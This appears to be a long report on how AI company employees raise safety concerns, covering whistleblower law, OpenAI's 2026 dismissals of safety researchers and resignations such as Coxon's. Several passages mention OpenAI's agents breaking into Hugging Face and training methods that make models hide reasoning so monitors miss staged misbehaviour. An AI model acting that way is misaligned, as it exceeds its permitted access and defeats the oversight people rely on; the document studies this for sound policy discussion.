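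Defenders can reply that a careful company sets standards for the others. It can publish its methods, show regulators that strict rules are workable, and make careless rivals look bad to customers and recruits. Company safety research is highly cited, which shows that other researchers use it, but not that rival companies have accepted burdensome limits because of it. Good evidence would be a rival that adopted a burdensome precaution soon after the careful company did, with no accident or new law to explain the change. Even then, a company could set standards from just behind the leader, as long as it was close enough for its restraint to be a sacrifice. A careful company can also lower standards, since rivals have an excuse to relax theirs when it does.

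### Whether prestigious staff are harder to ignore

Prestige may also help people who object. The headline of Nolan's report on Coxon's resignation called him only an "Anthropic researcher", which suggests that his employer was a large part of the story. Two senior colleagues then publicly supported parts of his account. An engineer who left an unknown start-up with the same warning would probably have received less attention, though nobody has made that comparison, and unreported objections are hard to count. If reporters and managers responded equally to similar objections from staff at famous and obscure employers, that would count against the idea that prestige helps objectors.

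A company's fame helps get a junior researcher's objections into the newspapers, but it also attracts many applicants for her job, so she may be easy to replace. Employees have leverage inside the company when they are hard to replace, for example because they understand an unreleased system that others would need months to learn. This is more likely to be true of senior people, who also have reputations of their own, so the senior signatories of the July 2026 petition may have mattered more than you would expect from their number. A junior researcher's reputation comes mostly from the company. She can keep some of it as a "former" employee, but she may struggle to get another job somewhere equally prestigious, which is a reason to stay quiet.

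A person's role at the company may also matter. A commenter on Ellen's post argued that a safety specialist's worries about AI are easier to dismiss than an engineer's, because worrying is part of the specialist's job. If so, the specialist would be in the position of Hirschman's in-house dissenters, and a company with a large, well-known safety team could become used to hearing warnings from it.

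Prestige, then, probably helps most junior researchers get publicity more than it helps them bargain. Publicity can still matter to a company whose reputation for safety helps it recruit, because a credible accusation of carelessness threatens that reputation. Nolan noted that Anthropic had largely avoided public rebukes from departing staff before Coxon. That could be because it behaved better than OpenAI or because its staff were more loyal, and the lack of complaints isn't enough to tell which.

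### Direct and borrowed evidence

The most direct evidence from AI concerns the effect of prestige on an objector's audience, but it consists of a few prominent cases without a comparison group. The job figures on attraction cover AI researchers, but the explanation of why prestigious jobs appeal to people is based on Harvard and Stanford students. Citation counts show that researchers build on the companies' safety work, but no one has tested whether they trust the companies' judgement about danger. The evidence on identity comes almost entirely from consulting. Of the missing studies, the experiment with company names would be the easiest to run, because it needs only a safety report, several versions of its title page and a few hundred willing researchers.

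## Raising concerns inside the company

A junior researcher who thinks her company is taking a dangerous risk usually has to tell someone with power over her career. Studies of other workplaces suggest that many people in this position keep quiet, and not only because they fear punishment. Companies whose staff report more problems internally tend to face fewer lawsuits. But American law covers only some of the concerns an AI researcher is likely to have. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, which gave their colleagues a new reason to wonder whether speaking up was safe.

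### Why junior staff keep quiet

Amy Edmondson, a management researcher, surveyed 51 teams at an American manufacturing company for *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999). She defined psychological safety as a shared belief among team members that they can take interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake or questioning a plan, without suffering for it. Teams with more of it were more likely to ask for help and talk about errors, and outside observers rated their performance higher. The survey can't show whether psychological safety or good performance came first, since a team that is doing well may find mistakes easier to discuss. Psychological safety also differs from safety climate, because team members can discuss a risk freely and still decide to take it.

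In a study of hospital units, Edmondson found that nurses with better managers recorded more medication errors, probably because they were more willing to report them. So when a research team reports no problems, its managers can't tell whether the team is careful or is afraid to report them.

For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees in fields such as consulting and finance, and 85% had at least once felt unable to raise an important problem with their boss. Their most common fear was being seen as troublemakers or complainers, which would damage relationships they relied on. About a quarter thought that speaking up would change nothing. A single occasion was enough to be counted in the 85%, so the figure doesn't mean that most concerns go unspoken. The sample is also too small to show how common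 each reason is. But a junior researcher needs references, a mentor and a place on other people's projects, so she has more reason than most to worry about being thought difficult.

James Detert and Edmondson, in *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011), asked why people stay silent even under bosses who seem open to criticism. They started with interviews at a large technology company and then studied other groups of employees. They identified five common beliefs:

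- A boss will take criticism of a project personally.
- You need solid data or a solution before you speak.
- You should not go over your boss's head.
- You should not embarrass your boss in front of others.
- Speaking up will hurt your career.

Detert and Edmondson found that people who held these beliefs more strongly were more likely to stay silent, even after allowing for other personal and workplace influences. The beliefs may be true, but they usually go untested, because someone who says nothing never learns how the boss would have reacted.

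The belief that people need solid data before raising a concern is especially problematic in AI safety. Suppose a junior researcher sees a model behave strangely in three of 200 test runs and can't reproduce it. If she waits until she can explain it, the model may already be in use. She would also be accepting the same burden of proof that Thiokol's managers placed on their engineers.

Silence also tends to spread across a team. If five juniors noticed the same fault, and each independently had a 30% chance of reporting it, the company would hear about it 83% of the time. But teammates share a boss and tell each other what happened to the last person who complained, so whatever keeps one of them quiet will probably keep the others quiet too.

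### Whether internal reports help

The best evidence on internal reporting comes from ordinary companies. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), by Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, uses records of more than a million reports from NAVEX Global, which runs hotlines and similar systems for American public companies. It compares how heavily each company's staff used its system with the company's later fines and lawsuits, allowing for differences such as size. In a summary for Harvard Business Review, Stubben and Welch linked a one-standard-deviation rise in use to about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and about 20% less in settlements over three years.

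Companies with more reports had fewer lawsuits, which suggests that reports don't only reflect wrongdoing and that managers who hear about problems early can fix some of them. However, nobody assigned companies to heavy or light use at random. A well-run company may both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits for other reasons, and Stubben and Welch could not control for everything that makes a company well run. All the companies they studied had a reporting system, so the study doesn't show what happens when a company introduces one. It also measured common events such as lawsuits, and its results may not apply to rare disasters.

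A report also achieves nothing if managers ignore it. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces a summary of a New York Times investigation. According to the summary, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives months before the July 2026 break-in, worried that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said OpenAI added no new security measures.

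This account changes how the Hugging Face incident compares with Challenger. If it is right, managers heard a specific warning and put the schedule first, which looks more like overriding an objection than like the normalization of deviance. The Times had seen the messages, although the employees were anonymous and outsiders can't read the whole exchange. On the influence test, the employees made a fairly specific request, had no obvious leverage and got nothing until after the break-in. Better monitoring might well have helped. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that when OpenAI replayed the incident, its new monitors flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead. OpenAI ran that replay knowing what had happened, so the monitors might do less well against a new kind of attack.

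NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* reports, citing five people, that OpenAI staff had also been taking security concerns to executives and the board since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. One complaint was that anybody with access to the company's code could see technical details of many projects. One of the five people said an executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work in August 2026. This large change roughly matches what staff had wanted, but it came a month after the Hugging Face break-in, which probably explains the timing better than complaints several years old. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and responds decisively to the risks it finds.

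### OpenAI's exit agreements

In 2024 former OpenAI employees won a much quicker change. The company had been asking departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise it or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned that spring, refused to sign. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), this put nearly $2 million of equity at risk.

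Vox reported the terms on 17 May 2024. Sam Altman said the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he was embarrassed by the clause and that he had not known about it. Vox then published company documents that contained such terms and bore his signature. He had therefore approved the documents, though he may not have read them closely. Within about a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed the agreement. It also released them from the promise not to criticise the company, unless the company had made the same promise to them.

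This is one of the clearest successes for staff pressure at an AI company. Kokotajlo and others wanted to keep what they had earned without promising silence, and they got almost all of that. Their leverage was publicity, because AI researchers take much of their pay in equity and recruits would have been wary of a company that might cancel it. The change has probably lasted for the people it released, because OpenAI released them in writing, but the company could in principle write different terms for people who leave later.

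Other pressures also helped. The two leaders of OpenAI's team on controlling superintelligent AI had resigned the same week, so journalists were already paying attention. Agreements that discourage people from going to regulators can also break American securities law. But OpenAI had used its terms for some time and changed them only within days of their publication, so the former employees deserve much of the credit. The episode may also have influenced Anthropic, which said in July 2024 that it would not enforce its own non-disparagement agreements against people who wanted to raise safety concerns.

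### The "Right to Warn" letter

Former employees could now criticise OpenAI, but they still could not reveal confidential information to support their criticism. In June 2024, Kokotajlo helped organise an open letter about this, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind signed it. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

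"A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", an open letter from current and former AI company staff, asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid staff from criticising them over risks, and to support a culture of open criticism. It also asked for an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation. Its boldest request was that companies not punish staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

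Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* objected that the group offered few details. In the accompanying New York Times interview, Kokotajlo's one specific complaint was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied at the time. Platformer accepted that confidentiality agreements might explain the vagueness. The same agreements stopped outsiders from checking whether the signatories had anything more serious to report.

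The letter had less influence than the row over equity. Publicity gave the signatories some leverage, but most had already left or stayed anonymous, and the companies stood to lose little by refusing the boldest request. OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was crucial. It also had an anonymous hotline, and it was already removing its harshest exit terms because of the articles in May. Later in 2024 it published its policy on raising concerns, which partly met one request. None of the companies agreed to the full list of requests at the time.

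The letter may have had more effect on lawmakers. California has since passed a law that protects some people who report dangers even when no law has been broken, and senators have proposed a similar federal bill. This protection was an unusual part of what the signatories wanted, although lawmakers were also hearing from campaigners and other whistleblowers.

### Who the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that train the largest AI models. Federal law has no equivalent. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) described it as still pending on 5 November 2026. In late September Grassley had tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The European Union (EU) has had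 a general whistleblower directive since 2019, and it has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026.

| | California's SB 53 | Federal bill | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Almost anyone who learned of the problem through work, including trainees and former staff |
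| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Security vulnerabilities, breaches of federal law on AI, or failure to respond properly to a specific danger | Breaches of the AI Act and of some other EU laws |
| To whom | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate | Federal officials, Congress or a manager | An internal channel or a public authority; the public in limited cases |

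The first row matters most for juniors. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticised late amendments to SB 53 that narrowed who qualifies for protection. A safety tester is probably covered, but an engineer who builds the training software may not be. Other California law protects any employee who reports a suspected crime or breach of regulations, but it doesn't help someone whose employer is doing something dangerous but legal.

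Suppose an engineer in her second year at a large Californian AI company works on making training faster. She notices that a new training method leads models to write down less of their reasoning. In a test with 100 staged acts of misbehaviour by each model, the company's monitoring system misses 10 by a model trained the old way and 40 by one trained the new way. Her team leader says the speed is worth it. No law requires a monitor to catch any particular share.

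SB 53 probably doesn't protect her, because assessing risk isn't her job. She could take the results to a colleague on the safety team, who would qualify for protection. But that colleague would need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities posed a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A worse monitor makes such an incident more likely but doesn't show which incident might happen.

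Her position could depend on what her employer has published. SB 53 requires large companies to publish a safety framework and follow it. If her employer had promised in its framework that its monitors would catch at least 80% of staged misbehaviour, the new method would break that promise, and her colleague could report a breach of the law. A vaguer framework therefore gives staff less protection.

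The federal bill would cover the engineer if she reasonably believed that the company had failed to respond properly to a specific danger. The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to reduce systemic risks, so bad monitoring might breach it, but European rules may not do much to help an employee in California. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill would protect her if she went straight to a newspaper or an outside research group. Labour law might help her if she complained jointly with colleagues, but otherwise she should assume that her employer could dismiss her.

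### The dismissals of October 2026

Around 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. They were 32, 28 and 27, but had more experience than typical junior researchers. Korbak had worked at Anthropic, Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute, and Balesni had helped found Apollo Research.

Their main concern resembled the imaginary engineer's. Many current models write out their reasoning as a "chain of thought", which people can read to check what the model is planning. In 2025 Balesni and Korbak led a paper, with Wang among the co-authors, urging companies to preserve this. According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report carried in Hindustan Times, staff at several companies discussed designs in summer 2026 that could reason for longer while writing down less of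 their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni and others at OpenAI wrote a similar one by August, and Balesni discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He said he had OpenAI's authorisation to talk to Greenblatt about the proposal and sent him a version without company secrets.

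Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. He argued inside the company that METR would not get enough access. The vice president of research and safety wanted to keep outsiders away from OpenAI's intellectual property. METR brought in Greenblatt to help analyse the records. Korbak talked to him on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

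On 1 September the technology site The Information published a story about a secret technique in OpenAI's Astra model that made the model's thinking harder to see. OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security staff questioned several employees, including these three, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the researchers' Signal chats with him were set to disappear. A week later OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at the same hour and dismissed them.

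The three researchers each described a different reason for their dismissal. The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduced Korbak's statement that OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni said the company told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said publicly that OpenAI had cited her access to an executive's email.

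Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their account to the company's safety committees in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter they published on 8 October. They denied leaking the Astra story, which they said had damaged their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They said that their outside conversations were part of their jobs, and that OpenAI was still writing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation while the investigation was under way. Wang had been given access to an executive's inbox for recruiting and had asked for that access to be removed, but the IT staff had not acted. When she opened a sensitive email by mistake, she told the executive within minutes.

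They asked OpenAI for three things: to keep its September promise to embed outside evaluators, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. They also warned that the dismissals had frightened their former colleagues, because people had lost their jobs for conduct that had seemed normal the month before.

OpenAI rejected this account. In a statement on 9 October, which Financial Express printed, its research leaders wrote that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". They referred to "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" but did not describe it. They denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns and wrote that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for doing so. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*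 (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI alleged a pattern of misconduct with several violations. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said Wang's access to the inbox was not itself the problem.

Both sides agree that the three had contacts with outside safety researchers and that OpenAI dismissed them after an internal investigation. Nobody has publicly shown that any of the three leaked confidential information, and Greenblatt denies passing any to reporters. Nor has anyone shown that OpenAI's stated reason was a pretext, though Korbak and Balesni believe it was. Balesni, quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), thought the company had punished them for putting safety above its near-term interests.

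All three were outspoken, but that is weaker evidence than it looks. They campaigned for models that people can monitor and for closer work with outsiders, so they knew a lot about the secret designs and talked often to people outside the company. Any search for the source of that leak would have reached them early, whatever their opinions. OpenAI also had reasons to tighten security that summer, and other employees had been urging it to do so for years.

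OpenAI has not publicly described a specific violation, though it could, for instance, name the rule and the date it took effect without revealing a secret. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi pointed out that an employer may have legal and ethical reasons to stay silent, but also that most outside commentators believed the researchers because of OpenAI's record. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, reportedly for leaking, has also claimed that the stated reason was a pretext and that he was really dismissed for taking security concerns to the board.

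The case that OpenAI retaliated would be much stronger if some of the other employees it questioned had also used disappearing messages with outsiders, but had never criticised the company and had kept their jobs. It would be much weaker if OpenAI treated everyone who broke the same rules in the same way. An investigator would need the company's records to find out.

Similar disputes have been just as hard to settle. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a risky product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her departure was unrelated to her objections. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reported a lawsuit by the engineer Devin Kim, who alleges that xAI dismissed him in September 2025, shortly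 before he was due to present safety concerns to its leaders. These are allegations, and they don't show how many people raised concerns and kept their jobs.

SB 53 makes such cases somewhat easier for employees to win. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Korbak's complaints to his managers might count as protected reports if they met the law's standard of danger. His conversations with METR probably would not, because METR is neither a public authority nor his employer.

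On 29 October, 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to Altman about the dismissals. Constantin reported that they asked him to promise not to dismiss people who share safety information, and to say exactly what the three had shared and why that justified dismissal. They also complained that OpenAI's reply to an earlier letter had left out the employees' warnings before the Hugging Face break-in. They asked for answers by 13 November, but a letter from members of Congress, unlike a subpoena, does not oblige a company to reply.

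OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first embedded assessors on 16 November. This partly meets the first request in the researchers' letter, but OpenAI may have had other reasons. It had said on 9 October that it was already finalising the contracts, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quoted the company linking the programme to its commitments under a White House accord. The letter may have made it harder for OpenAI to drop METR, but it evidently did not secure the access its three authors wanted, since they all objected to the terms.

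### The channels companies now offer

The companies' internal channels differ mainly in who receives a report and whether it can reach anyone outside. Under OpenAI's published policy, staff can take concerns to managers, the legal or personnel departments, or an anonymous hotline. Anthropic set out a narrower channel in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety document. Staff can anonymously report possible breaches of the policy to the executive in charge of it, and reports about that executive's conduct can go to the board. Anthropic also promises in that document not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people raising safety concerns in public. Google's code of conduct provides a helpline for concerns of every kind.

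All of these send a report first to someone the company employs. That may be enough when the leadership doesn't know about a problem, but it is less useful when the leadership knows and disagrees, as in the emails before the Hugging Face break-in. SB 53 adds some pressure by requiring large developers to give covered employees an anonymous channel, update them monthly on the status of their reports, and pass reports to officers and directors at least every quarter. Anonymity protects juniors less than it seems to, because perhaps only four people on a small team could have seen a particular test result.

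Embedded assessors could offer staff another way to be heard, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described limits to this at OpenAI. Under Apollo's terms, assessors contacted by an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to talk to more people, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

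According to the terms thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential details, but not just because a finding is unflattering. These terms safeguard the published report but do little for a frightened junior employee, since the company would learn who she was before she had explained what was wrong.

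Anthropic's agreement with METR looks more open. It gives METR's people access to offices and internal systems much like employees', and Anthropic has told staff they should share information with them. But it excludes some categories of information that Anthropic considers especially likely to leak, including its models' architecture. An employee worried about an architecture that hides a model's reasoning, Balesni's main concern at OpenAI, might therefore still have to raise it with her own managers.

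## What resignations have changed

Resignations over safety have seldom changed the policy that prompted them, though some have had large effects elsewhere. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 got the quickest response so far. Within four days the heads of both companies he had criticised, Anthropic and OpenAI, were publicly calling for slower development. But OpenAI had started moving in that direction before he left, and Anthropic had been working towards its most concrete promise since 2025.

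Someone who resigns can deprive the company of a skill it needs, tell outsiders something they did not know, or help found a rival. Losing a skill matters only if the skill is scarce, and the effect depends on the skill. The next model may be late if the engineer who keeps a large training run going resigns, but the company may go faster if it loses a researcher who tests models for dangerous behaviour, because that researcher's findings might have delayed the model.

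Outsiders learn most from a resignation when the person describes something specific that others can check. The person's sincerity is also harder to doubt if leaving meant losing a lot of money. Founding a rival takes years and a lot of money, and it puts pressure on the old employer only through competition.

### Rotblat and the General Electric engineers

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, went to Los Alamos in early 1944 to work on the Manhattan Project. He thought the only good reason to build an atomic bomb was to deter Germany from using its own. Late that year he learned that the Germans had given up their bomb project, and he asked to return to Britain. In his 1985 essay *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he recalled that security officers had a file accusing him of planning to pass secrets to the Soviet Union. He rebutted the accusation but agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was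 leaving.

Rotblat's departure had no visible effect on the Manhattan Project. He had asked only for permission to leave, thousands of people remained, and he kept his reasons to himself, so they could not make anyone else reconsider. The project tested a bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. Rotblat's influence came later, through the Pugwash conferences, which he helped to found in 1957 so that scientists from both sides of the Cold War could discuss arms control. He and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Leaving Los Alamos gave him moral authority, but leaving was not essential to this work, since Eugene Rabinowitch, another founder of Pugwash, had stayed on the Manhattan Project.

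Three engineers, Dale Bridenbaugh, Richard Hubbard and Gregory Minor, resigned together from General Electric's nuclear division in California in February 1976 and were free to explain why. Bridenbaugh had been reviewing the Mark I, a reactor containment that the company had sold to many utilities. He concluded that its designers had not allowed for some of the forces that a serious loss of coolant would produce. He wanted the plants to shut down until engineers knew whether the containment would hold, but the operators kept them running. Within weeks of resigning, the three engineers testified to Congress. They also campaigned for a California ballot measure to restrict nuclear power.

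Voters rejected the measure by about two to one that June. Days before the vote, the state legislature had passed milder laws, one of which blocked new reactors until there was an approved way to dispose of their waste. That rule lasted for decades. The legislators were reacting mainly to the ballot measure, which campaigners had launched before the resignations, so the engineers deserve only a little of the credit. Federal regulators later required operators to strengthen the Mark I, but regulators and the industry had begun studying the problem in 1975. The engineers probably contributed most by describing a particular fault in a particular design, which other engineers could check.

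### Anthropic's founding

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left in December 2020 and founded Anthropic with several colleagues the following year. They made no public demand of OpenAI. Amodei later told the podcaster Lex Fridman that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive, which shows a clear preference for what Hirschman called exit over voice.

OpenAI lost people who were hard to replace. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) describes Amodei as a pioneer of the GPT-3 project, which led to ChatGPT. But the loss did not cripple the company, which launched ChatGPT only two years after he left. It might have done so sooner had he and the others stayed.

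The larger effect came from having a new competitor. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the strategy as a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic shows that a careful practice is workable and rivals copy it to compete for staff and customers. Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of one of its practices to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done so, those companies "almost without fail" become more interested in the practice. Amodei is an interested party describing his own success. thezvi adds in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much the practice mattered to them.

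In at least one case, a company's safety policy probably made it easier for others to adopt similar ones, though it was not the only reason they did. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied stricter safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind did the following May. All were fairly specific written rules. But the research group that became METR had been promoting such policies to several companies, and the British government had asked companies to publish their safety policies before its summit in November 2023.

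But the departures also added another well-funded company to the race. According to Big Technology, Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from zero in 2021 to nearly $4.5 billion in July 2025. Amodei concedes that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". These departures have had the largest and longest-lasting effect of all the resignations discussed here. Whether they have made AI safer depends partly on how much Anthropic has sped up its rivals, which nobody knows.

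### Jan Leike and the 20% promise

In July 2023 OpenAI created a "superalignment" team to study how to control superintelligent AI. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led it. OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years.

Both men resigned in mid-May 2024. On 17 May Leike wrote publicly that safety culture at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team that week, less than a year after creating it, and moved the remaining members to other research groups. Fortune reported later that month, citing several people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received its 20% and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests.

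That summer, after Leike had said that OpenAI was not keeping its pledge on computing power, Sam Altman reaffirmed a commitment to dedicate at least 20% of the company's computing resources to safety, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. The original pledge was to give research on superintelligence 20% of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023. If OpenAI had 100 units then and 1,000 two years later, it would have to give that research 20 units, or 2% of the new total. Altman's version would grow with the company, but it covered safety work of every kind across OpenAI, which could include the routine testing and filtering of products. The company could therefore keep it without giving any more to research on superintelligence. OpenAI published no figures with the new pledge, so outsiders could not check whether it was being kept.

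Leike had wanted more computing power and a higher priority for safety. By leaving, he gave up the leverage his expertise had given him, and the leverage he gained from publicity lasted a few weeks. OpenAI disbanded the team he had wanted to strengthen. Its board did set up a safety committee on 28 May, and Altman, who was initially a member, left it that September. That change matters more than the restated pledge, because an independent committee can in principle delay a release. The resignations probably hastened it, but OpenAI was also being criticized for its exit agreements at the time, and it announced the committee along with news that it had begun training its next major model.

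Leike joined Anthropic before the end of May to do similar research, so his expertise stayed in the field but moved to a competitor. OpenAI then had fewer people inclined to object. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned that spring, estimated in August 2024 that about half of the company's roughly 30 staff working on long-term safety had left. If he was right, these departures were the kind of exit Hirschman worried about.

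### The resignations of February 2026

Two researchers resigned publicly in the same week of February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote an open letter saying that the world was "in peril". He did not ask the company to reverse a specific decision. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI as it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, and wrote in the New York Times that she feared the company would exploit what users had confided to the chatbot. She proposed specific remedies, such as independent oversight of how the company uses personal data. OpenAI went ahead with the advertisements. Both resignations received wide coverage for several days, but no change in policy could reasonably be traced to either.

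### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon was 27 and had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI. He had moved to Anthropic about four months earlier, attracted by its reputation for safety. He announced his resignation on X on Tuesday 8 September 2026. (Nolan, writing the next morning, gave the day as Monday, but Bloomberg and the New York Times both had Tuesday.)

He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. OpenAI's staff, he argued, did not understand the stakes, while Anthropic's did but were racing regardless. He urged researchers at both companies to stop telling themselves that it was "happening anyway" and to demand different conditions. In an interview that weekend, he said he wanted the companies to agree to some sort of slowdown.

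According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Anthropic's employees must stay for six months before any of their equity vests, and Coxon gave his up by leaving two months early. He pointed out that he no longer had anything to gain from a high valuation for Anthropic, which counters the common suspicion that talk of dangerous AI is a kind of advertising. He still owned equity in OpenAI, but it is hard to see how his accusations would have raised its value.

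He revealed no secret and accused nobody of breaking a rule. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he expected that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". He also thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped colleagues justify pressing on. Because his complaint was a forecast, outsiders could not verify it the way engineers could verify Bridenbaugh's calculations. No single event prompted it. He told the New York Times that his worry had been gradual and emotional until it "kind of snapped".

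Coxon's resignation was unusual because people who still worked at AI companies publicly agreed with it. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks of Anthropic did so within a day. Marks added that researchers had no reliable way to align AI systems, only methods that could "nudge" them towards better behaviour. The Irish Times reported that, by the end of the week, Julie Steele of OpenAI had said that AI companies needed to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind had written that he was worried AI would kill everyone. Joe Benton, who had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon, said that companies were "underinvesting in safety" (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*). Benton planned to work on independent evaluations of AI, so his skills may help outsiders to check Anthropic.

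Coxon's message was already familiar inside Anthropic, where one employee wrote in a group chat that it was "what we’ve all been saying", only public. Outsiders learned that so many insiders were saying it to one another. Surveys had reported similar fears among researchers for years without attracting much notice, whereas Coxon's post had more than 150 million views within about three days. People evidently find a named person who has just given up a fortune more persuasive than survey results.

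Anthropic could easily replace a researcher who had been there for four months, so his skill gave him almost no leverage. His leverage came from publicity, at a time when both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public and Anthropic depended on its reputation for caution.

### What happened before and after

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face. OpenAI says the world will need to pace AI at some point. Staff at several companies sign a petition on pacing. |
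| August | OpenAI pauses much of its model development for two weeks. |
| 6 September | Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, calls for companies to coordinate a slowdown as needed. |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns. |
| 9 September | OpenAI calls for mandatory national safety requirements. |
| By 10 September | Altman tells staff that OpenAI is open to slowing down alongside rivals. |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for slower development and promises access for outside evaluators. Altman promises the same access. |
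| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. |
| 15 October | Anthropic announces employee-level access for six METR staff. |
| 16 November | OpenAI names four outside assessors. |
| 30 November | Amodei announces a delay to Anthropic's next training run. |

OpenAI's August pause, the most expensive step in this sequence, came before Coxon had said anything. CNA's *Altman tells staff OpenAI is open to slowing AI development*, a Reuters report, attributes the pause to the Hugging Face break-in and says the company used the time to strengthen its defences. The pause was short. Nolan reported that on 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its best public model. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* said in mid-September that OpenAI's largest planned run, presumably a different one,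 was still on hold.

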